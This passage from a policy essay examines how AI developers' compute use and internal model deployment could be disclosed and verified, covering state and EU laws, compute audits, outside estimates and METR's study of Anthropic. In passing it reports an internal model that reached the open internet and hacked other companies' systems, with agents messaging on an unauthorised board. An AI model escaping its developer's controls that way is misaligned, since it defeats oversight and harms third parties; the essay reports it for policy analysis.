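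A related proposal, internal model transparency, would make companies share models instead of methods. A company that used a model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Suppose one company builds the best coding model and uses it to catch up with a rival in science. The rival could use that coding model too, and might stay ahead because it has better scientific data. Automating AI research would then bring less of an advantage, so companies would invest less in it. Rivals and independent testers could also look for dangers in models like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

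The closest thing to this in practice is much narrower. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies were negotiating access to each other's commercial models for safety tests. Their joint evaluation in 2025 also covered only public models, and ICLE, a law and economics centre, cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may be an obstacle to including unreleased ones. A company could undermine the proposal by offering rivals a weakened version of its model or charging an absurd price. Access to a model also wouldn't show, even roughly, how many copies its developer was running.

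Critics answer that openness speeds up everyone by pointing rivals towards research that works, helping them raise money and giving them better models to copy. The case for internal model transparency partly concedes this, saying that letting lagging companies back into the race would probably speed up progress at first. Critics add that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but openness also lets it flow the other way.

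Defenders of openness reply that rivals are already going about as fast as they can. They also expect foreign governments to find out anyway, and cite the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. They argue that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on, so secrecy mainly keeps the public from reacting. This is a decent argument about China but a weaker one about American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. The disagreement is mainly about how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and whether a company with a longer lead would use it for safety.

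### Compute figures and algorithms

Both sides are arguing mainly about algorithms and models, which differ from compute figures in what they give a rival. Suppose a rival has 100 units of compute and learns a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. It can now do what would have taken 200 units, on this run and every later one. If it learns instead that a competitor used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP between March and June, its 100 units can do no more than before. It may have learned that a run of that size is worth trying, which saves it at most the resources needed to find that out itself.

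ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. It describes several ways of following, including training on American models' output, copying efficiency gains American companies have already proven, using the same practice environments and datasets, spying, and reading blog posts about promising techniques. Unlike a compute total, most of these give the follower a method, a model or data it can use directly.

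A breakdown of compute by training phase reveals more. If reinforcement learning rose from 5% of a developer's training compute to 50%, rivals would learn that it keeps improving models at that scale, which might save them months of doubt. It makes sense to delay publishing that breakdown until the model has been out for a while, with a fixed limit on the delay. By the same reasoning, a developer has little excuse for withholding last year's compute total.

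American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. According to LawAI, companies can claim secrecy more easily for specific "nuts and bolts" than for general information, because competitors can copy specifics directly. xAI argued that California's AB 2013, which requires a high-level summary of training data, takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that these disclosures threatened any trade secret, according to Lawfare, and xAI appealed. The case concerns data, not compute, but a company could probably defend its job log as a secret much more easily than its annual compute total.

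## Which figures go to the public, to regulators and to investors

Developers have rarely had to defend a compute total as a trade secret, because few laws entitle anyone to see one. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a right to a model's training compute. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models that use training compute to determine which models are covered, but none requires developers to report the figure. No rule in the table requires developers to report how they divide their compute or how many copies of a model they run.

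| Rule | Training compute | Internal use | Who receives it, and when | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI (since August 2025) | Operations, training time, energy use | No figures | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice form (voluntary) | The same, plus how the developer measured it | No figures | As above | None of its own |
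| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | No figure | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No figure | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
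| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | No figure | The same | Emergency Management Agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What European regulators can ask for

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep and update. They have to hand it over only if a regulator asks, and the public has no right to it. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their model counts as posing a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

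The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The form includes a field for how much compute the model uses on a sample inference task. This figure helps a regulator estimate how much energy an answer uses, but not how many answers the model produces or how many copies of the model are producing them.

A single training total per model also gives little detail. In the earlier worked example, an official would see only 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless the developer volunteered a breakdown when explaining its method, the official couldn't tell that reinforcement learning made up more than a quarter of the total, or that the developer had abandoned an earlier attempt.

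The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training starts. The Commission can therefore know that a run is planned, but the notice wouldn't show whether the company later paused it.

### What the American states ask for

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

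California's SB 53 requires a developer releasing a covered model to publish the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. In the text of the law that AGORA reproduces, training compute appears only in the definition of who is covered.

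If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, it also has to send a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A company could meet this requirement without giving any figures about the models it is running. For example, it could explain why it thinks an unreleased model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but leave out that 14,000 agents are running on that model.

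These summaries don't have to be quarterly, though people often describe them that way. A developer in California can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Illinois has similar wording but gives its agency some say, though it is unclear whether that covers the schedule itself or only updates to it. New York also allows an alternative, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows, although the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions only the three-month interval.

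An earlier draft of California's law would have required developers to publish every assessment of dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk from internal use, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature). Lawmakers later removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly, 2025). The final law also exempts the summaries from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents every year, but it doesn't have to do the same for internal use, so the public might not get even aggregate information about it.

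New York's law is very similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. But New York also requires large developers to register every two years, and it lets the new office share internal-use summaries with other agencies, including the attorney general, who enforces the law.

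The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, goes further than either. Large developers must register every year from 2027. From 2028 they must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The fines in the table come from a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

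### The federal reporting rule that lapsed

The United States briefly came close to having a compute reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports would cover the training, the protection of the model's parameters and safety test results.

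The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its chips were connected in one data centre and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information quarterly. Companies would have had to report any covered run or cluster they had, or planned within six months, and then answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

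The rule's six-month lookahead would have helped outsiders check Anthropic's delayed pretraining run. If the rule had been in force, a report for the second quarter of 2026 would have covered runs planned for the rest of the year, so the department could have asked Anthropic for its start date months before the delay. But quarterly reports would not have helped them check OpenAI's 11-day pause in September unless the department had asked for daily figures.

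### Gaps in the rules on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill treat models that a company uses only internally. It identifies problems with which uses the rules cover, how the rules deal with change, and what regulators can find out.

California and New York require a company's safety framework to describe how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but defines "putting into service" to include a developer's own use. An unreleased model that writes its developer's training code fits both the exemption and the definition.

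This ambiguity is limited, at least in California. The word "extensively" appears in the rules for the framework, but the duty to send summaries covers any assessment of internal use, so a company can't avoid sending one by arguing that its use was light. It might avoid sending one by not writing an assessment, although its own framework would probably commit it to writing one.

Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes to disclose and can treat each one as too small to matter. The European code lists increases in inference compute and access to more tools as reasons to update a report, but the developer only has to do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that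 the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety argument.

A numerical trigger would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a law could require a new report whenever internal inference on an unreleased model has doubled since the last report. The company would then have to measure internal inference continuously, which a fleet report requires anyway.

The hardest problem is that a regulator may not know which developers to ask. To find out whether a law covers a developer, the regulator needs to know how much compute the developer has used for training, but may have no power to demand that figure until it has shown that the law applies. Registration in New York and Illinois partly solves this. The registration statement identifies the company, its offices and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns at least 5% of it, but doesn't list the company's models.

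Regulators also can't easily check what they receive. The summaries in California and New York don't have to include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no provision for independent verification in either law. In Europe, a developer has to submit its detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mostly see a high-level description of its safety procedures.

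Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper published their analysis, and the law's audits could close part of this gap. The auditor has to check compliance with a section that covers the internal-use summaries and bans materially false statements about risk. Read literally, this section means the auditor should check whether the company's statements are true as well as whether it filed its documents on time. How well she can check the statements depends on which records she sees.

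None of this helps with a company that has little revenue. Suppose a well-funded laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, sells nothing and uses the model only for its own research. California wouldn't require it to write a framework or send summaries, because its revenue is below $500 million, or to publish a transparency report, because it never releases the model. It would still have to report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

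Even the incident rules may not cover what happens inside a company. The Institute for Progress argues that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The laws' definitions mostly support this. An incident has to involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, for instance, but a lawyer could argue that agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board met the last condition.

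Regulators may learn only from an employee that a developer's summary is false or incomplete. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates for the employee who made the report, and quarterly updates for directors. Illinois requires the same three things, so Davis Wright Tremaine is wrong to credit it with going beyond California here. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

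### Carnegie's guide to implementing SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report is mainly a guide for the officials carrying out the law rather than an audit of how well companies complied in the first year.

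It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation of models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It calls for a response to the possibility that AI systems fully automate AI research, which SB 53 doesn't address.

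So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company's records or order an audit. The attorney general can sue, and could presumably get documents that way, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Kwon and Casper's account follows the law's text more closely on this point than the Carnegie report's summary does.

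Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes that hard to verify while companies keep their training compute totals private. California could help by requiring each company to report the total for any model above, say, half the threshold, which would reveal little that a rival could use.

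Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. The report discloses these moves. They put people who know the subject well close to the decisions, but they are also a reason for readers to look carefully at any advice that would make things easier for the companies.

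### Why it matters where a company makes a claim

A company can make the same statement about a pause in a blog post, a safety framework or a document for investors. The penalty for lying and the statement's value as evidence both depend on where the company makes it.

In the earlier example of a two-week pause, a 30% chance of faked figures left an outsider 73% confident that the pause was real. Suppose the company instead had to report the same figures in a document where a lie could cost it billions, and this cut the chance of faking to 5%. The chance of seeing a drop without a pause would fall from 33.5% to 9.75%, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 2.7 to about 9 and the outsider's confidence to 90%.

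California's $1 million penalty is too small to do this alone. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European fine is more serious, because 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The Commission can fine companies for supplying incorrect information as well as for supplying none.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether in official filings or elsewhere. A company could break the law if it announced on its blog that it had stopped training because a model had escaped its controls, but had actually kept training. A false claim about how much compute goes to safety is harder to fit under this rule, because "safety" can include work unrelated to catastrophes.

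The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that claimed 10% and counted its grading models as safety work could say that it had used a reasonable definition. This defence would be much weaker if the company had first published a definition that left grading models out. Publishing definitions therefore makes a figure easier to enforce as well as to understand.

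Investors have stronger legal protection. A company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the American public. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares may be liable too, unless they can show they checked the claims with reasonable care. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and their price fell by 10% when the truth came out, the claims could approach $2 billion.

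The compute figures the press has reported from Anthropic's filing are mostly in dollars, but the filing also disclosed the delayed pretraining run. Investors need to know about a delay because a late model may mean late revenue. They have less reason to care whether safety research took 6% or 4% of research compute, so a company's lawyers could reasonably leave that out.

A listed American company reports its results every quarter, and an independent accountant audits its annual accounts. If those accounts give compute spending, outsiders can compare the audited total with any breakdown the company publishes elsewhere. Prices and unused capacity would complicate the comparison. But if a company told the public it had cut its research by two thirds while its accounts showed research spending still rising, it would have to explain why.

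A listed company also has to be more careful about what it says outside its filings. Investors can sue over a false blog post if it affected the share price, but they generally have to show that the company knew the post was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Fraud law also covers what a private company tells a few investors, such as the figures for computing capacity that OpenAI gave to its own. But outsiders may never see the document, so this channel is the least useful of these for checking a public promise.

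### Proposals for publishing more

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much more about how they are automating their research. Its list includes how each company divides its actual compute use among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other training, other research and serving customers. It also includes the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones, how often people review each type of task, and how internal models compare with public ones. These figures would cover most of what a reader needs to follow the pace of research. But the list doesn't separate out safety work, so it wouldn't help anyone check a safety compute pledge like OpenAI's 20%.

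The Institute thinks the public interest in these company figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity, but it advises against requiring companies to publish them. It would legally require public disclosure only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It may be cautious because one of its criteria for good policy is to avoid setting up a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

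Another of its criteria is that policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies. Voluntary disclosure does badly on this criterion. If one company publishes its compute breakdown and its rivals don't, the rivals learn something without revealing anything, and the open company also gets the critical press coverage. Industry norms could spread these disadvantages if every large developer joined, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how quickly developers can stop disclosing information when nothing requires them to continue.

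The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bring much of the state approach to the federal level. According to the Institute for Progress, a developer's public framework would have to explain how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours. None of these provisions would require a compute or fleet figure. The Act was still a bill when the Institute reviewed it.

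The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would go further by requiring a company to report an internal model that had shown, without being prompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Regulators would then learn that such a model exists, which current state laws don't guarantee, but they still wouldn't know how many copies were doing research.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, and the reported terms don't include publishing compute figures. An external auditor could still receive detailed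 figures if the companies agree to share them.

Compulsory reporting is unlikely to burden small firms, because they would struggle to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, that many operations take about 71 million GPU-hours, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A company that can afford this can also afford to pay someone to report the figures. The burden on small firms is still the usual objection to compulsory reporting. California lawmakers accepted it, and SB 53 states that rules should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

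The objection that disclosure burdens small developers is more persuasive in Europe, where documentation duties start at much lower levels of compute, and for detailed figures such as weekly breakdowns and daily fleet peaks. A developer with one training run and a few dozen staff may not keep the job log needed to produce them. The objection is weaker for a simple training total. Writer is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, yet it disclosed all nine compute items in the Transparency Index when they disclosed almost none. Regulators could require a total from every covered developer and a breakdown only from the largest.

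New York may be able to try this without passing another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's new office can issue regulations that add "reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could ask for training compute by phase or the peak number of agents running internally, though a developer might argue in court that asking for such figures goes beyond what the legislature intended.

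## How outsiders can check the figures

If New York asked for these figures, its officials would still have to verify them. They could compare the figures with outside estimates, have an auditor examine the company's records, rely on an assessor who had worked inside the company, or measure what the chips were doing. Each check needs more access than the one before.

### Estimating compute from outside

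Epoch AI estimates how much compute the largest developers use without seeing their records. For OpenAI, it starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumes the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Then it divides the power among the chips, allows for the servers and networking around them, and converts the result to H100-equivalents.

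The estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, while Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 830 watts for the same computing power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore run 1.3 million H100s if it had only H100s, or the equivalent of 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million. To get an error range, it gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values and calculates how much the estimate changes.

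| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
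| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | None given | Its data centres in Memphis |

The xAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which warns that its estimates are more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is less independent than it looks, because it starts from the capacity OpenAI reported to investors. If OpenAI exaggerated that number, the estimate would be too high as well. So Epoch AI also made a second estimate, using the going price of a chip-hour to convert the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 into a number of chips. The result, 1.64 million, was very close to the first estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods differed more, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

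Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to check. The starting figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors, and OpenAI is a rival, not a neutral source. That figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or capacity that arrived late in the year. Physical evidence gives only a low minimum for Anthropic's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

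Outsiders can use these estimates to detect a large lie about a total, but not a moderate one. If OpenAI hid a fifth of its chips and reported 1.39 million, the figure would still fall well within the range. Even an honest report could differ from the estimate, because the figure can change by 10% to 25% depending on whether it includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models.

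Outside estimates are close to useless for checking a breakdown of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns between 4.25 and 5.85 million AI chips, a range whose top is about 1.4 times its bottom. For DeepMind's part of that compute, the top is 2.5 times the bottom. Some of the extra width comes from not knowing how many chips were running, but much of it comes from guessing DeepMind's share, and Epoch AI calls its guess for 2024 "fairly unprincipled".

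Executives and analysts at least hint at how compute is split between divisions of one company. Outsiders have no comparable evidence on the split between safety and capabilities research, since both use the same chips, electricity and cloud contracts. Epoch AI's estimates also describe a single day at the end of the year, so outsiders can't use them to confirm a pause in September.

### Auditing the log

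An auditor should start with the chips rather than the company's log of jobs, because a company that wanted to hide a job would leave it out of the log. She makes her own list of chips from purchase records, cloud contracts and visits to data centres, multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, and compares the result with the chip-hours in the log plus the reported idle time.

In the earlier example of a fleet of 100,000 H100s, the log and the idle time add up to the 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. Suppose the company owns 40,000 of the chips and says it rents the other 60,000. The auditor asks the cloud company for its bills and finds that it charged for 66,000. The fleet therefore had 35.6 million chip-hours available, and 2 million of them, nearly 6%, are missing from the company's figures. There may be an innocent reason, such as the extra chips arriving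 before anyone connected them, but the auditor now has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

She also has to start from the log and check that the jobs it lists really ran on the chips as recorded. A company that wants to hide research will leave jobs out, while one that has promised a minimum share of its compute for safety is more likely to pad safety jobs or invent them. To catch padded or invented jobs, she picks jobs from the log and looks for what they should have left behind, such as code, saved models and results. For chips the company owns, she'd want serial numbers and electricity readings instead of bills.

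All this establishes how many hours the chips ran and which jobs used them. It doesn't establish whether the company put the right label on each job. For that, Dean and Larsen rely partly on their random sample of 30 project descriptions. If a share *m* of the compute has the wrong label, the chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic as before, is:

1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰

The auditor also has to recognise a mislabelled project when she sees one. If she recognises only half of them, the effect is the same as halving *m*.

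| Compute mislabelled | Caught if she recognises every case | Caught if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |

An outside checker would need to sample 59 projects to have a 95% chance of catching mislabelling if 5% of the compute were mislabelled, and 299 if 1% were. Reports every two weeks would give her 780 draws a year, so if 1% of the compute stayed mislabelled all year, the chance of drawing none of it would be less than one in a thousand. The bigger problem would then be recognising a mislabelled project when she drew one, because a description that fooled her once would probably fool her again.

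A sample is also much better for detecting mislabelling than for measuring it. If she finds two mislabelled projects out of 30, her best estimate is 7%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 22%. If she finds none, she can be 95% confident that it's below about 10%. That is precise enough for some purposes. In Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, non-capabilities research takes 4% of the company's compute, so mislabelling a tenth of it would affect only 0.4% of the total.

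Dean and Larsen worry most about two sources of larger errors, compute left out of the company's own count and capabilities work classified as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying. If a company caps one category, every team has a reason to classify its own work as another, and the figures become less accurate. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which would at least force someone senior to ask. They also acknowledge that executives might deceive the auditor, or that staff might deceive the executives.

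They conclude that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under so much pressure to get around it. They hope for an error of around 6%, but only with extra auditing measures. That figure rests on their own argument about how reliable an audit would be, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate measured on real audits. It would also be a large error for some rules. Under the 15% cap on capabilities compute that they discuss, an error of six percentage points means the real share could be 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

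### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An assessor inside the company can ask about things the logs don't show, such as why progress has sped up. The most thorough published attempt at this so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of work for one person in total.

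METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. thezvi reproduces its list of the data it received, which includes:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- training compute in many areas, and records of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- spending on inference for AI agents over time
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code written, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them
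- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration spent a lot of time collecting data and commenting on the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

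METR based its main result, the doubling described earlier, largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

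METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its most important finding for anyone drafting a compute disclosure, because even a perfect record of Anthropic's training compute would have contained no sign that the pace had doubled.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, without AI's help Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

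In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to a whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait the same three weeks for a training run to finish.

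The main estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models to do well on tests more than Anthropic does, making the wider comparison misleading. The index also covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check, unlike much research.

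### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

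Readers can still tell roughly what was left out. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the list above is a summary. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep progress from speeding up further. METR's conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months is public, and so is its admission that its view changed several times as it learned more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

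Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the matter.

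This is a good reason to keep a research method secret, but a weaker reason to withhold quantities such as headcount or the growth of training compute. It is weaker still as a reason to keep the full report from a second assessor bound by the same confidentiality. Every extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but two teams that reached the same conclusion independently would be much more convincing than one. thezvi instead endorses having Congress subpoena the evidence.

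Redaction sometimes causes less trouble. In 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR saw the redacted passages and judged that publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and readers could follow most of that argument themselves. This time, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

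### How much to trust the conclusion

The best argument for trusting METR comes from a companion review it published on the same day. Anthropic's public risk report, from August, had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

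The public statement was true, at least on that indicator, but a reader would hardly guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the figure might be 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which nobody who had only the public version could have caught. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed with the company in May, when it found that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

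METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this kind of work, but it accepts free access and tokens from the companies and needs their permission to return. Anthropic also supplied all the internal data. The finding that its models are improving twice as fast may not have hurt Anthropic much, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome the news.

The likelihood ratio shows roughly how much the redactions weaken the evidence for outsiders. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half. She thinks METR would announce a doubling 80% of the time if this is true and 20% if it isn't. The ratio is 4, so the announcement raises her confidence to 80%. If Anthropic had published the evidence, other researchers might have caught half of METR's mistaken announcements, which would raise the ratio to 8 and her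 confidence to 89%.

A more suspicious reader might put METR's chance of a false alarm at 50%. That reader would reach 62% without the evidence and 76% with it. These numbers are invented, but redactions plausibly do the most damage when readers have little reason to trust the assessor. A group less established than METR would persuade very few people under the same terms.

Some of the conclusions deserve more trust than others. Readers can see enough of the test scores to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Whether it has doubled is much less certain, because the public estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 and most of the evidence that might narrow that range is hidden. The claim that no bottleneck lies ahead deserves very little weight, because Anthropic removed the analysis and METR isn't confident in it.

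### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. McCandlish says the METR study began well before this commitment and is separate from it, but he cites the study as an example of why such evaluators are a good idea.

An embedded evaluator could check some claims much better. METR's researchers mostly reviewed past records that Anthropic had collected for them. An evaluator already working inside a company when it announced a pause could ask to see the cluster's job queue that afternoon and again a week later. She could also be told a run's planned start date before any delay, which outsiders lacked when Anthropic postponed its pretraining run.

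None of that would help the public if the company could redact her answer. METR's terms protected its highest-level conclusions from redaction and let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. An embedded evaluator needs at least the same protections. For a promise about compute, the only other thing she needs is the freedom to say something like "the run used no compute from September 20 to 30". An evaluator who works alongside the staff every day may come to see things their way, so it would help to replace evaluators from time to time.

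### Checking the chips directly

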